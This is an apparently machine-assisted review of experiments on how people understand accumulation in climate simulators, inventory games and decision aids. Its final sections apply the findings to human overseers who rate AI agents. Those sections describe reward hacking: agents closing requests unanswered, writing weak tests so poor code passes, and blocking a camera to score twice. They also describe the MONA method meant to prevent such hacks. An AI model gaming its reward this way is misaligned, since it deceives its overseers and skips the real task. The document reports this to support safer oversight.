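A simulator, also called a microworld, is a computer model in which a person sets the flows, sees the stock respond and tries again. The user learns how the stock changed as well as whether an answer was wrong. They can also work through a century of carbon emissions in a few minutes.

Practice with a simulator could improve a person's ability to steer a stock, which means choosing flows that bring it to a target and keep it there. It could also improve their ability to predict or explain how a stock behaves, which the department store task requires. O'Neill and colleagues warned against using a test of one skill to measure the other.

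### One round of practice

Varun Dutt and Cleotilde Gonzalez built the Dynamic Climate Change Simulator (DCCS) at Carnegie Mellon University. In the version that *Human control of climate change* (Dutt and Gonzalez, 2011) describes, the screen shows the atmosphere as a tank of orange liquid. Emissions enter through a pipe at the top, and a pipe at the bottom drains the CO2 that oceans and plants absorb. The tank holds 769 gigatonnes of carbon when the simulation starts in 2000, and a line marks the goal of 938 gigatonnes.

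The person types in yearly emissions from fossil fuels and deforestation, then presses a button. The simulator runs forward two or four years at those rates, and the liquid rises or falls. Graphs below the tank show past concentration, emissions and removal, and a counter adds a penalty for any year spent too far from the goal. The person sees how far the liquid is from the line, adjusts the emissions and presses the button again.

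In this version, people control only the inflow. The simulator calculates the outflow:

removal per year = r × (carbon in the atmosphere − 677)

The 677 is a baseline level in gigatonnes, and r is either 0.016 or 0.012. With the higher value, removal starts at about 1.5 gigatonnes a year and emissions at 8.2, so the tank gains 6.7 gigatonnes in the first year. By the time the tank holds 938, removal has grown to 4.2 a year. Emissions must then be no higher than 4.2, about half their starting level, to keep the liquid from rising past the line. That cut takes several decisions, because the simulator lets fossil fuel emissions fall by at most 14% per decision.

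### Learning to hold a stock steady

*Learning to Control a Dynamic Task*, by Gonzalez and Dutt, describes what people learn by repeating such rounds in an even simpler simulator. In its stock-control task, people try to keep 4 gallons of water in a tank for 100 periods. Water flows in at a rate they cannot control, and they see how much came in only after each period ends. Each period, they choose how much water to add and how much to drain.

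People got better at controlling the water in the tank with practice. They came to realise that they didn't need to add water, only to drain as much as was flowing in. But they had more trouble with some inflows than others. In the first experiment, the inflow either rose in a straight line from about 2 gallons per period to 10 or fell from 10 to about 2. The tank held 4.3 gallons on average when the inflow rose and 5.9 when it fell. A second experiment used curved inflows, which people found harder to handle than straight ones. Over the first 50 periods, the tank averaged 4.8 gallons with a rising inflow and 7.9 with a falling one, but over the last 50 there was no reliable difference.

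Gonzalez and Dutt conclude that people find decreasing inflows harder to manage. They may be right, but the decreasing inflow was also much larger at the start. Participants in that group began with 10 gallons per period, more than twice what the tank was supposed to hold, while the others began with about 2 and had time to learn before the inflow grew. An experiment that started both inflows at the same rate could separate the effect of the direction of change from the effect of the early inflow's size.

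The climate simulator adds longer delays. Dutt and Gonzalez had 53 students make 50 decisions each to keep the carbon in a simulated atmosphere within 15 gigatonnes of the target. They varied how quickly the atmosphere lost CO2 and how often the students could change emissions.

| Removal | Years between decisions | Median gap, first decision | Median gap, last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster (r = 0.016) | 2 | 162 | 6 |
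| Faster (r = 0.016) | 4 | 163 | 12 |
| Slower (r = 0.012) | 2 | 163 | 8 |
| Slower (r = 0.012) | 4 | 163 | 59 |

The gaps are in gigatonnes. In three of the four groups, the typical student finished within the target range. In the fourth, which had slower removal and less frequent decisions, carbon swung above and below the goal, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Even with faster removal, only 65% of students ever kept carbon in range for eight periods in a row, compared with 41% with slower removal.

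Dutt and Gonzalez take the shrinking gaps as evidence of learning, but some shrinkage was inevitable because the tank started well below the line. If a student never touched the controls, the tank would reach 938 after about 30 years. Students had to cut emissions to keep it there, so the small gaps at the end show that most of them could hold the tank near the line. But a student who understood the system perfectly from the start would also begin with a gap of more than 160 and end with one near zero. A second run from the same starting point would better test what students had learned from the first.

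### Steering a stock without understanding it

A person can do quite well in the simulator by cutting emissions when the level in the tank is above the goal and allowing more when it is below, but whether this works depends on the delays. Suppose someone leaves emissions at their starting level until the tank reaches the goal, then cuts them as fast as the simulator allows. According to the simulator's own equation, the carbon would overshoot by about 7 gigatonnes with faster removal and decisions every two years, which is within the permitted range. With slower removal and decisions every four years, it would overshoot by about 28 gigatonnes. Whether the same strategy looks competent therefore depends on the version of the simulator.

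Gonzalez and Dutt reproduced much of people's behaviour in the water task with a mostly reactive model. In each period, the model closes part of the gap between the water level and the goal, and offsets the net inflow predicted from recent experience. A person who followed this rule could keep the tank near 4 gallons without being able to sketch how the level would change without intervention.

Another result from Moxnes and Saysel, which Dutt and Gonzalez summarise, shows how much people rely on being able to correct themselves. Participants who had to enter emissions for all ten decades in advance had to predict the CO2 stock, and they tended to overshoot the goal. Those who saw the result of each decade before deciding on the next could change their strategy along the way.

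Researchers could test prediction directly by asking people, before each press of the simulator's button, what the level will be afterwards. Most have instead taken the simulator away and given people a paper problem.

### From the simulator to a paper problem

Dutt and Gonzalez tested this in the original DCCS experiment, with 120 adults. Half of them used the simulator to guide CO2 along a given path by setting emissions and removal, and then did the climate stabilization task on paper. The other half did only the paper task. *Interactive Climate Change Simulator an Effective Learning Tool*, a summary by the North American Association for Environmental Education, reports that the people who had practised relied less on the correlation heuristic and violated mass balance less often. It does not give the size of these differences.

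The summary also reports that practice helped people with a background in science or technology more than it helped others. When they worked only on paper, both groups relied on the correlation heuristic. After using the simulator, those with such a background did significantly better than the rest. They also made fewer mass-balance violations whether or not they had practised.

This experiment is weak evidence of transfer because people were given the same problem twice. Someone who had just found emissions that worked in the simulator could draw them from memory. Kumar and Dutt (2018), in *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, point out this weakness and try to remove it by changing the problem between practice and test.

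Their first experiment had 100 science and engineering students at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi, in four groups of 25. Two groups played two rounds in the simulator, setting both flows every five periods. One of these groups had a different cover story in each round, controlling blood glucose in one and room temperature in the other, but the stock had to rise and level off along the same path in both. This group then did the temperature problem again on paper, along with the equivalent CO2 problem, which was new to them.

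The other group that practised kept the CO2 story but worked with two different paths. The concentration rose and levelled off in 2100 in one round and in 2070 in the other. On paper, these students got the first path again and a new one, in which the concentration fell before levelling off. The new path is demanding because emissions have to stay below removal while the concentration falls, whereas during practice emissions had always started above removal. A student who only remembered the emissions that had worked during practice would get the new path wrong.

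The remaining two groups did the same paper problems after playing Tetris for as long as the others had used the simulator.

| Practice | Paper problem | Correlation heuristic: Tetris | Correlation heuristic: simulator | Mass-balance violation: Tetris | Mass-balance violation: simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose and temperature | Temperature (practised) | 96% | 24% | 92% | 20% |
| Glucose and temperature | CO2 (new story) | 92% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
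| Two rising CO2 paths | Rising CO2 (practised) | 56% | 28% | 84% | 48% |
| Two rising CO2 paths | Falling CO2 (new path) | 76% | 32% | 76% | 40% |

These improvements are large and extend to the new problems. Students who had never practised with CO2 made far fewer errors on CO2 problems, and students who had practised only with rising concentrations did better on a falling one. The first result is especially encouraging because Gonzalez and Wong's participants got little help from practice problems that looked different from the test.

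The mass-balance figures are more reliable. Kumar and Dutt counted an answer as using the correlation heuristic if emissions and concentration had a correlation of at least 0.8, but such an answer can be right. For example, if emissions rose from 8 gigatonnes to 10 and leveled off while removal rose from 4 to 10, the concentration would also rise and level off, in a curve much like that of emissions.

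The results from the two Tetris groups are another reason for caution. Both groups did the same problem about a rising CO2 concentration, yet 92% of one and 56% of the other relied on the correlation heuristic. Neither group had any practice, but this 36-point gap is larger than one of the drops the researchers attribute to the simulator. It could be partly chance, or reflect the other problem each group did. On mass balance, the groups were much closer, at 88% and 84%.

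The benefit of practice was large enough to detect with groups of 25, but groups this small give only a rough estimate of its size. On the falling path, violations of mass balance dropped by 36 points, but by a standard approximation the true drop could be anywhere from 10 to about 60. Kumar and Dutt report p < .001 for this result, although their test statistic corresponds to about .01.

Comparisons between kinds of practice are even less certain. Kumar and Dutt conclude that varying the story and varying the path are "equally powerful", because the differences between them were not statistically significant. But on the same CO2 problem, 24% of the students who had practised with other stories violated mass balance, compared with 48% of those who had practised with CO2 itself (p = .07). Compared with varying the path, varying the story may halve the rate of violations or make no difference.

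Tetris is also a weak comparison, because it takes up the same amount of time but teaches nothing about emissions, removal or concentration. Students who spent that time drawing stocks on paper, with someone to correct them, might have improved as well, as Phuah's students in Bergen did. Without such a group, the experiment can't show that watching the stock move caused the improvement. Kumar and Dutt ask whether people learned something about the climate or just learned to use the simulator to complete the paper task. The task came immediately after practice and asked them to draw the same two flows they had been setting on the screen.

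### When one round was not enough

Kumar and Dutt's second experiment tested whether harder practice leads to better learning. Ninety students took part in three groups of 30. One group played a single round in the simulator, following the smooth rising path from the first experiment. Another also played a single round but followed a more complicated curve that covered about the same range. The third group played Tetris. Everyone then did the paper problem with a falling concentration.

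| Before the paper problem | Correlation heuristic | Mass-balance violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 60% | 90% |
| Simulator, smooth path | 63% | 83% |
| Simulator, complicated path | 50% | 83% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With 30 people per group, practice might have made mass-balance violations anywhere from 10 percentage points more common to 24 points less common. Practice could therefore have helped modestly, but probably not as much as in the first experiment, where the benefit on the same problem was 36 points.

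Kumar and Dutt suggest that following several quantities at once overloaded people's working memory, leaving them little capacity to learn. This doesn't explain why the smooth path failed too, since it was one of the two paths that students practised successfully in the first experiment. They also suggest that one round was too few, which fits the results better. But the second round in the first experiment used a different problem, so the students may have benefited from seeing what the two problems had in common. Researchers could test this by giving one group the same problem twice and another group two different problems, and Kumar and Dutt propose a comparison of this kind for future work.

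In a short training session, a single run through a simulator may teach people how to operate it, or how to follow one particular path, without changing how they approach the next problem.

### A simulator in a mock negotiation

The largest study of a simulator tested it as part of a group exercise called *World Climate*. Participants play delegates to the United Nations climate talks and try to agree on emissions that would keep warming well below 2 °C. Their pledges go into C-ROADS, a climate model that calculates the results in about a second on a laptop.

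*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) studied 39 role-play sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants ranging from schoolchildren to retired people. Each session lasted 1.5 to 3 hours. A facilitator introduced the subject, and six delegations negotiated and announced their pledges. The facilitator then entered the pledges into a simulation model and showed everyone the outcome.

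According to Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first pledges always fall short. Emissions often peak around 2030 or 2040 and then decline slightly. Many participants expect the CO2 concentration to decline too, but the model shows it still rising. When participants ask why, the facilitator uses the model's graphs to explain that the concentration rises as long as emissions exceed removal, often comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. The participants then negotiate again.

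Surveys before and after the session tested whether participants understood how CO2 accumulates. The average score rose from 0.33 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread of the scores is consistent with right-or-wrong marking, so the share of people who answered correctly probably rose from a third to a half. With 794 people answering both times, the gain is far too large to be chance. But about half still answered incorrectly after the session, which had included an explanation.

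Only those 794 people, 39% of participants, completed both surveys, and they may have been the ones who gained the most from a session. Rooney-Varga and colleagues found little sign of this. The 794 had started with a similar understanding of accumulation to people who completed only the first survey, and gains were similar in sessions with high and low response rates. People required to attend for an unrelated course also made similar gains, so the results do not depend on volunteers who were already interested in climate change. In the United States, participants who opposed government regulation of markets improved from 31% to 53%.

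The design cannot show how much of the improvement came from the simulator. There was no comparison group, and everyone also heard a presentation, negotiated with others, listened to an explanation of the carbon bathtub and answered the same survey twice, any of which could have helped. The explanation is an obvious candidate, because it covered the principle that the survey tested. But people may have paid attention to it only because the simulator's results had just contradicted their expectations.

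Researchers could separate these possibilities by running some sessions in which the delegates negotiate and hear the same explanation but never see the model respond to their pledges. In other sessions, people could use the model without negotiating or hearing an explanation. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest comparing *World Climate* with more traditional ways of communicating, and leaving out the first survey for some participants in case it draws their attention to what they are supposed to learn.

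After the session, participants were more likely to say that they would cut their own emissions, discuss climate change or take political action. But these intentions did not increase significantly more among people whose understanding of accumulation had improved than among other participants. They increased more among those who had come to feel more urgency or more hope.

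## Do better understanding and decision aids lead to better decisions?

People can make better decisions about a stock by learning to reason about it, or by using a tool that does the reasoning for them, such as a formula on a card, a spreadsheet, a simulator or an AI assistant. A manager who has learned how stocks behave can apply that knowledge to a problem they weren't trained on, while a tool helps only if it is at hand and set up for the right problem.

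A good score on a paper test doesn't show that a person will make good decisions, with or without a decision aid. In the department store task, people are told which quantity is the stock, see both flows for every minute, and answer questions about a period that is already over. A manager placing an order has to estimate future sales, allow for the weeks before a delivery arrives, and weigh the cost of running out against the cost of holding too much. If the person had an aid during the test, a good score shows only that the person and the aid together can solve a problem when someone else provides the numbers.

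### Understanding accumulation and managing an inventory

Researchers have often assumed that people who misunderstand accumulation will manage stocks badly. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker tested this assumption with 79 final-semester students at a German business school.

Each student ran the production of one pump part for 26 simulated weeks, deciding every week how many units to start making. Production took three weeks, and the finished units reached the warehouse in the fourth. Customers initially ordered 1,000 units a week, but ordered less after late deliveries and more after very good service. Students had to minimise total costs, which included setting up production, storing units, delivering late and losing orders. Profit on extra orders counted as a saving. The warehouse started with 4,000 units and nothing was in production, so students who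 waited for the warehouse to run low started production too late.

Most students did badly. Strohhecker's benchmark rule, which matched production to demand while gradually closing the gap between actual and desired stocks, ended with a gain of about €8,500. A typical student ended with costs of about €209,000. Someone who simply started making whatever customers had ordered that week would have ended with costs of €146,905, and 33 of the 72 students with usable results did worse. Copying the latest orders takes no grasp of accumulation, so even a better-than-average result in this game does not prove understanding.

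After the game, the students took a test with five problems, including the bathtub task, a version of the department store task set in a bank, and questions about the budget deficit and the national debt. They earned money for doing well on both the game and the test. The average test score was 49%.

Students with higher test scores had lower costs, with a correlation of −0.31 (p = .008), so test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in costs. But more intelligent students may do better at both. Strohhecker had intelligence scores from the school's entrance assessment for 63 of the students, along with their grades in economics and business courses. After adjustment for intelligence and grades, the standardised relationship between test scores and costs shrank to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .48). Leaving out the other students explains little of this change,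 because the unadjusted figure for the same 63 was −0.28.

The sample is too small to establish Strohhecker's claim that the effect "vanishes almost completely". The published figures imply that a test score 25 points higher was associated with costs about €55,000 lower before the adjustment and €19,000 lower after it. The true adjusted difference could be anything from €72,000 lower to €34,000 higher. Understanding accumulation may therefore matter as much as it first seemed to, or not at all. Strohhecker calls the results preliminary and plans a larger sample.

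Even a strong correlation would not show that teaching people about accumulation cuts their costs, because Strohhecker didn't teach anyone. The students also played the game before they took the test, so playing it may have improved some of their answers.

Knowing how a warehouse fills and empties may also be only a small part of playing this game well. One student kept making too few units and ended with costs of about €755,000. Strohhecker's explanation is that the student did not see how poor deliveries were driving customers away. Someone who scored full marks on the bathtub task could make the same mistake, because that task has no customers who react to the water level.

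### Explaining the system to the person who manages it

In *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017) gave people knowledge about a system and then measured how well they managed it. Participants ran an imaginary economy for 250 turns, with the goal of at least doubling its size by the end. On each turn they set a growth target between −5% and +5%, then saw the new size of the economy, the CO2 concentration and the global temperature.

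Economic activity produced emissions, which added to the stock of CO2, while natural sinks removed a fixed fraction of that stock each turn. More CO2 raised the temperature after a delay, and warming then held back the economy:

change in the economy = growth target − (damage constant × warming × size of the economy)

A high target therefore brings benefits early and damage later. Once the world has warmed enough, the economy shrinks even at the highest target.

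Half the participants read an explanation of these links before they started. They read that the damage would come late and be hard to reverse, and that "it is advisable to keep CO2 concentration from escalating too high". Some participants in each group had a different cover story, in which the same equations described a population of bacteria, so that Sewell and colleagues could check whether opinions about climate change were driving the results.

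The first experiment had 100 psychology students in Melbourne, and the second had 112 people in the United States, recruited online. In both, people without the explanation produced a boom followed by a bust. People who had read it set lower targets, and their economies grew throughout. (One sentence about the second experiment says that the uninformed group set the lower targets. The labels are presumably the wrong way round, because that group ended up with worse CO2 and temperature results.)

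| Participants | Cover story | Informed group's lead in the final economy | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Climate | 0.8 standard deviations | 14% |
| Students | Bacteria | 1.7 standard deviations | 42% |
| US adults | Climate | 0.6 standard deviations | 9% |
| US adults | Bacteria | 0.5 standard deviations | 7% |

The leads in standard deviations are approximate conversions from the published test statistics. All four differences were statistically significant. The explanation also had a large effect on CO2 and temperature. For each, partial eta squared (a measure of the share of variation explained) was .41 among the students and .18 among the US adults.

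These are big effects for a few sentences of text, and they lasted for 250 decisions. The uninformed participants also saw the state of the economy and the climate after every turn, but for much of the game this feedback was misleading because high targets kept producing growth. By the time the damage became visible, it was often too late to undo. A short explanation beforehand may be most useful in systems like this one, where the consequences of decisions appear too late for people to learn from them.

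The explanation also included advice on what to do, so the experiments cannot show that it worked by improving understanding. Someone could do well by following only the advice about CO2 and setting low targets. Reviewers raised a similar objection, and Sewell and colleagues replied that informed participants had adapted their targets, raising them towards the end. That is weak evidence of understanding, because participants in general raised their targets over time. Sewell and colleagues suggest testing another group that is told to set low targets at first but not told why. If that group did equally well, the explanation of causes would have added nothing.

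Andersen, Maxwell and colleagues distinguish detailed "design" logic, about how a system works, from simpler "operator" logic. An operator's rule such as "keep CO2 low" may be enough in one system but useless in another. Sewell and colleagues tested people only on the system that the text had described, so their results provide little evidence on whether general lessons about stocks and flows would improve decisions.

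### A simulator beside the problem

In their third experiment, Kumar and Dutt let students use the climate simulator while working on a paper problem, instead of practising with it first. The 60 students, all from science and engineering backgrounds, had to draw the emissions and removal that would make the CO2 concentration fall and then level off in 2100.

Thirty of them could enter emissions and removal for each of ten decades into a simulator and see the resulting concentration within a second or two. They could rerun it with different figures as often as they liked before drawing their answer. They ran it three times on average and seven times at most. The other 30 played Tetris for an equivalent time and then did the problem without help.

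| Error on the paper problem | Without the simulator | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation heuristic | 60% | 30% |
| Mass-balance violation | 90% | 43% |

Both differences were statistically significant. By a standard approximation, the simulator reduced mass-balance violations by 26 to 67 percentage points. That is a large benefit for a tool that students used only a few times and that did not give them the answer.

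On the same path, having the simulator available during the task worked about as well as two rounds of practice in Kumar and Dutt's first experiment, and much better than the single round in their second. But the students who used it as an aid had an advantage, because they could test the exact path they had to draw and copy figures that worked.

Surprisingly, 13 of the 30 students with the simulator still violated mass balance. This may be partly because Kumar and Dutt's marking required emissions and removal to be within half a gigatonne of each other in 2100. A gap of one gigatonne a year during the last decade would change the stock by only 10 gigatonnes out of several hundred, which is hard to see on a graph, so a student could match the curve closely by eye and still fail. Students who ran the simulator more often did not make fewer errors, though a sample of 30 could reveal only a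 fairly strong relationship.

### Better displays and a ready-made rule

A paper problem about CO2 has no consequences for the person who gets it wrong. Researchers have also tested aids in games where each decision affects the next, such as STRATEGEM-2, which they have used repeatedly.

The player runs the sector of an economy that makes capital goods, such as machinery. The sector's production capacity shrinks by 10% every two-year turn, and the player decides how much new capacity to order. At the start, a capacity of 500 units covers 450 units of outside orders and 50 units of replacements. In year 4, outside orders rise to 500 and stay there. Capacity, K, must now cover these orders and replace its own losses, so K = 500 + 0.1K, which gives about 556.

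Players usually go far beyond this level. Their orders for new capacity join the same queue as everyone else's, so the queue grows and they order even more. When the extra capacity arrives, the queue clears and they stop ordering. Capacity then shrinks turn by turn until there is another shortage.

Sterman argued in 1989 that people play badly even with perfect information and perfect knowledge of the system. Vicente complained in *Improving Dynamic Decision-Making in Complex-Systems Through Ecological Interface Design* (1996) that research on dynamic decision-making paid little attention to screen design. Howie, Sy and colleagues, including Vicente, disputed Sterman's claim in *Human-computer interface design can reduce misperceptions of feedback* (2000). They put all the relevant information on a single screen and tested players' knowledge of the game before and after they played.

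Bois describes the results as mixed in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, but Howie and colleagues concluded that presenting the information better improves scores. Players' knowledge of the game was still far from complete afterwards. If both findings are right, the new screen helped people make better decisions without giving them a full understanding of the system. An earlier redesign by Richardson and Rohrbaugh was less successful, with half the players improving and half getting worse.

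Bois then used Howie and colleagues' screen to test teaching and a decision aid in the same experiment. The participants were 150 students at the University at Albany. Some read the original instructions, while others worked through an on-screen tutorial that explained the idea of equilibrium. Half of each group also received a card with a rule for deciding how much capacity to order:

order = 2 × capacity lost this turn + ½ × (total queue − capacity) − own orders not yet filled

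Bois scored players by the average gap between capacity and demand over two games, so lower scores were better. Bois excluded 12 people with extremely high scores from the analysis. The tutorial and the card each improved scores (p < .05), and the published statistics suggest that each cut the typical score by somewhat more than a quarter.

The card should have helped far more than that. Anyone who followed the rule exactly would have scored about 67, while the typical score across all groups was about 550. Bois saw some players throw the card away and others give up on the calculations partway through. An aid that would work almost perfectly if followed can still do little if people don't trust it or find it tedious.

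The wording of the card was also confusing. It included a note to use zero if a figure came out negative. Bois meant this to apply to the final order, but the note appeared beside the term for the shortfall, which is the queue minus capacity. Suppose capacity is 700 and the queue is 550, including 50 of the player's own orders. The rule gives an order of 140 − 75 − 50 = 15. That is less than the 70 units about to wear out, so capacity will shrink, as it should. A player who replaces the negative shortfall with zero orders 140 + 0 − 50 = 90 and so keeps expanding a sector that is already too big.

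The tutorial and the card each had significant effects only among people who strongly agreed that they had done their best. Bois concludes that low motivation can hide the benefit of an aid. This is plausible, but Bois asked about effort after the games, when people already knew their scores. Those who had done well may have been more willing to say that they had tried hard.

The format of feedback also matters. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002) had people manage an inventory with feedback in either graphs or tables. People given graphs performed better, but those given tables showed stronger evidence of learning. Both groups took about the same time to respond. When participants explained their decisions, they showed they understood what made the task complex, but they couldn't deal with that complexity effectively in either format.

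A trend, such as a weeks-long fall in inventory, may be easier to see in a graph. People using a table have to find the trend themselves, which is harder but may teach them more. Another possible explanation is that the table group had more room to improve. Either way, a company picking a display for its staff and a teacher picking one for a class could reasonably choose differently.

Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, compared helping people while they managed simulated software projects with training them beforehand. Participants who could call up graphs and summaries of the important variables while they worked did best, followed by those who had an hour of training first. This result favours the aid over training, at least while the aid is available.

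### What an aid leaves to the person

All these tools can accurately add up flows over many periods, project a stock into the future, and show how two plans compare. People make many of their errors in these steps, so it makes sense to use a tool for them. But someone still has to decide which stock to look at, estimate the flows, and choose how far ahead to look.

In Strohhecker's game, a tool that tracked only the warehouse would show four weeks' supply at the start, which seems like enough. It would miss a second stock, the units in production, which was at zero and would cause a shortage in week four. People could realistically choose the wrong quantity to track, since many of Kainz and Ossimitz's students drew the amount of water in a barrel when asked for the inflow.

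The choice of time horizon can reverse a decision. In Sewell and colleagues' economy, a correctly calculated forecast that stopped too early would favour a high growth target, because it would show the boom but not the later bust.

Errors in the flows are harder to notice because they start small. Suppose a depot holds 1,000 boxes of a medicine and receives 100 more each day. The manager tells a forecasting tool that patients use 98 boxes a day, but they use 103.

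| Day | Forecast stock | Actual stock | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,002 | 997 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 970 | 50 |
| 30 | 1,060 | 910 | 150 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 700 | 500 |
| 300 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 |

The manager underestimates the outflow by less than 5%, yet forecasts a growing surplus when the depot is on course to run out of boxes on day 334. Such a small error can reverse the direction of the forecast because the net flow is a small difference between two large flows. Here, underestimating an outflow of about 100 boxes a day by five makes a loss of three a day look like a gain of two.

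An estimate that goes out of date can do more harm. If patients start out using 98 boxes a day, as the manager believes, but use rises by a tenth of a box each day, the forecast is off by 505 boxes after 100 days and the depot runs out on day 163. The manager should worry most about errors that are always in the same direction, because errors that are too high one day and too low the next largely cancel out.

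The remedy takes little effort in this case, because boxes are easy to count. Counting them every 30 days would stop the constant error from growing beyond 150 boxes, and the first count would show that the estimate of daily use was too low. To learn this from the count, the manager has to compare it with the forecast and realise that one of the estimated flows must be wrong, which takes some understanding of accumulation even though the tool does all the adding.

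### Taking the aid away

Kumar and Dutt did not test the students on another problem without the simulator, so the students may have learned something about accumulation or merely found figures that worked. Bois did not retest people without the card, and no such test appears in the published summaries of the studies by Atkins and colleagues and by Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid. Howie and colleagues tested players' knowledge after the game, but answering questions about a system is different from managing it on an ordinary screen.

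Brockhaus and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a proper test. Pictures of tubs and buses helped students, but the benefit disappeared once they went back to line graphs. A simulator might have a more lasting benefit, because people have to choose the flows themselves and see when their choices fail.

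## Which aids might help people judge the cumulative effects of an AI agent's actions?

An overseer is a person who judges or rewards an AI system's actions but doesn't choose them. Overseers often have to judge an action before its effects have built up. None of the stock-flow experiments tested people in this role. The evidence for giving overseers any of these aids therefore comes mostly from students who solved problems about stores and carbon dioxide, and their results may not carry over to overseers.

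### When a forecast becomes the reward

Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later. This can lead an agent to discover reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well that its designers would not want. For example, an agent rewarded for shrinking a queue of customer requests might learn to close requests without answering them.

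Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for hacks that take several steps. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns only from the reward for its current action, which has two parts:

reward = immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later outcomes don't affect the reward. If a plan works for reasons that the overseer can't foresee, the agent gets no extra reward for it and has no incentive to learn it.

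In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. When trained with MONA, using the same ratings for each step, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The drawback is that the agent now relies on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer misjudges how an action's effects accumulate, the mistake goes directly into the reward, and no later outcome corrects it.

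Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect foresight in a small grid game where an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view and scoring twice. They simulated imperfect foresight by calculating the long-run value of each action and adding random noise. The agent behaved well more consistently when the foresight was accurate. Even with a lot of noise, letting the agent learn from rewards a few steps ahead could produce good behaviour without cheating, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

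Random noise is probably a milder problem than the correlation heuristic. Overseers who share a misconception make errors in the same direction, so collecting more ratings won't cancel them out. The experiments don't show how often people would make such errors, because the approval came from AI models or calculations.

People also can't rate every action in a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested predicted approval in the same grid game. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, so short training may explain much of the gap. A model trained on people's ratings would presumably copy their misconceptions.

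### A backlog that keeps growing

Suppose an AI agent helps run a support desk with a backlog of 200 requests. Each day 40 requests arrive and staff close 30, so the backlog grows by 10. The agent can take one of two actions. Action A clears 60 requests once. Action B improves the desk's software so that staff close 4 more requests a day from then on.

After t days, the backlog is 200 + 10t with neither action, 140 + 10t with A, and 200 + 6t with B.

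| Day | Neither | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 150 | 206 |
| 5 | 250 | 190 | 230 |
| 15 | 350 | 290 | 290 |
| 30 | 500 | 440 | 380 |

An overseer who judges by the first day's change will strongly prefer A. Compared with doing nothing, A cuts the backlog by 60 requests that day and B cuts it by 4. By day 30, B's reduction has grown to 120 requests, while A's is still 60. An agent that learns from first-day ratings will keep choosing one-off clearances over improvements that do more good in the long run.

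B doesn't stop the backlog from growing, though. Staff close 34 requests a day while 40 arrive, so the backlog grows from 200 to 380 in a month. An overseer could misread this in two ways. One who sees closures go up may assume the backlog will go down and approve B as a cure. One who sees the backlog grow may decide that B failed and give it a low rating. But approval is meant to reflect improvement, so the overseer should compare 380 with the 500 requests that would have built up without B. To hold the backlog steady, an action would have to raise closures or cut arrivals by 10 a day.

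The better action also depends on what the overseer wants to reduce. Suppose it is the total time requests spend waiting, counting one request-day for each request in the backlog at the end of each day. A saves 60 request-days every day from the start. B saves 4 on the first day, 8 on the second, and so on, and its total catches up with A's only on day 29, when each has saved 1,740. This is two weeks after the backlogs are equal. A tool can calculate both dates, but the overseer has to decide whether to compare the actions by backlog or by total waiting time.

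### Applying the aids to the backlog

The table lists the closest evidence for each of four aids, none of which comes from overseers.

| Aid | Closest evidence | What the overseer must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Running balance | Cronin and colleagues' counting exercise, which seemed to help only students who could already do the sum | The starting backlog, both flows, and that each day begins with the previous day's total |
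| Short forecast before the rating | Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu's forecasting prompt, which helped people compare two growing totals | How far ahead to forecast |
| Simulator beside the rating form | Kumar and Dutt's simulator, which roughly halved mass-balance violations when students used it during the task | What the action does to each flow, and for how long |
| Prior training | Sterman's course, whose students made fewer wrong drawings than an earlier class without the lessons | How to recognise a stock when nobody points it out |

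A running balance would list the backlog at the end of each day under A, B and neither. The form should carry each total forward automatically, because many of the students who failed the counting exercise wrote down the daily net flow instead of the total. An overseer who made that mistake would write 6, 6, 6 for B and never see its backlog fall below A's. The list also has to cover more than five days, because after five days it would show 190 requests for A and 230 for B, which would reinforce the wrong choice.

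A short forecast has the same problem. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu asked people to look only five weeks ahead, but their two totals started level, so the one growing faster would lead at any later date. In the backlog example, A starts 60 requests ahead, so even a perfect forecast for any day before day 15 would show A ahead. The question on the form could instead be how long B's extra closures would take to add up to 60. That is 60 ÷ 4 = 15 days, and working it out requires no forecast of the backlog. This question would be quick to test, although it suits only a choice between a one-off effect and a steady one.

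With a simulator, the overseer could enter the flows, see the three backlogs as lines on a graph, and change the assumptions. If B's benefit disappeared after ten days, B would remove only 40 requests in total and A would stay ahead. If the agent could repeat A on day 15, the backlogs under A and B would be equal on day 30. Kumar and Dutt's students ran their simulator only three times on average, so an overseer might not think to try these cases. A rating form could require at least one run in which the benefit is smaller than expected.

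A trained overseer could see without any tool that B leaves the backlog growing, because 34 is less than 40. Training might also help the overseer notice, before calculating anything, that one action changes a level and the other changes a flow. An agent's log might list them only as "cleared old requests" and "improved reply templates". Sterman's students were taking a course about stocks and flows and had a graph of people entering and leaving a store, so their results don't show whether trained people would notice the difference in a log.

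### Showing simulated consequences before the rating

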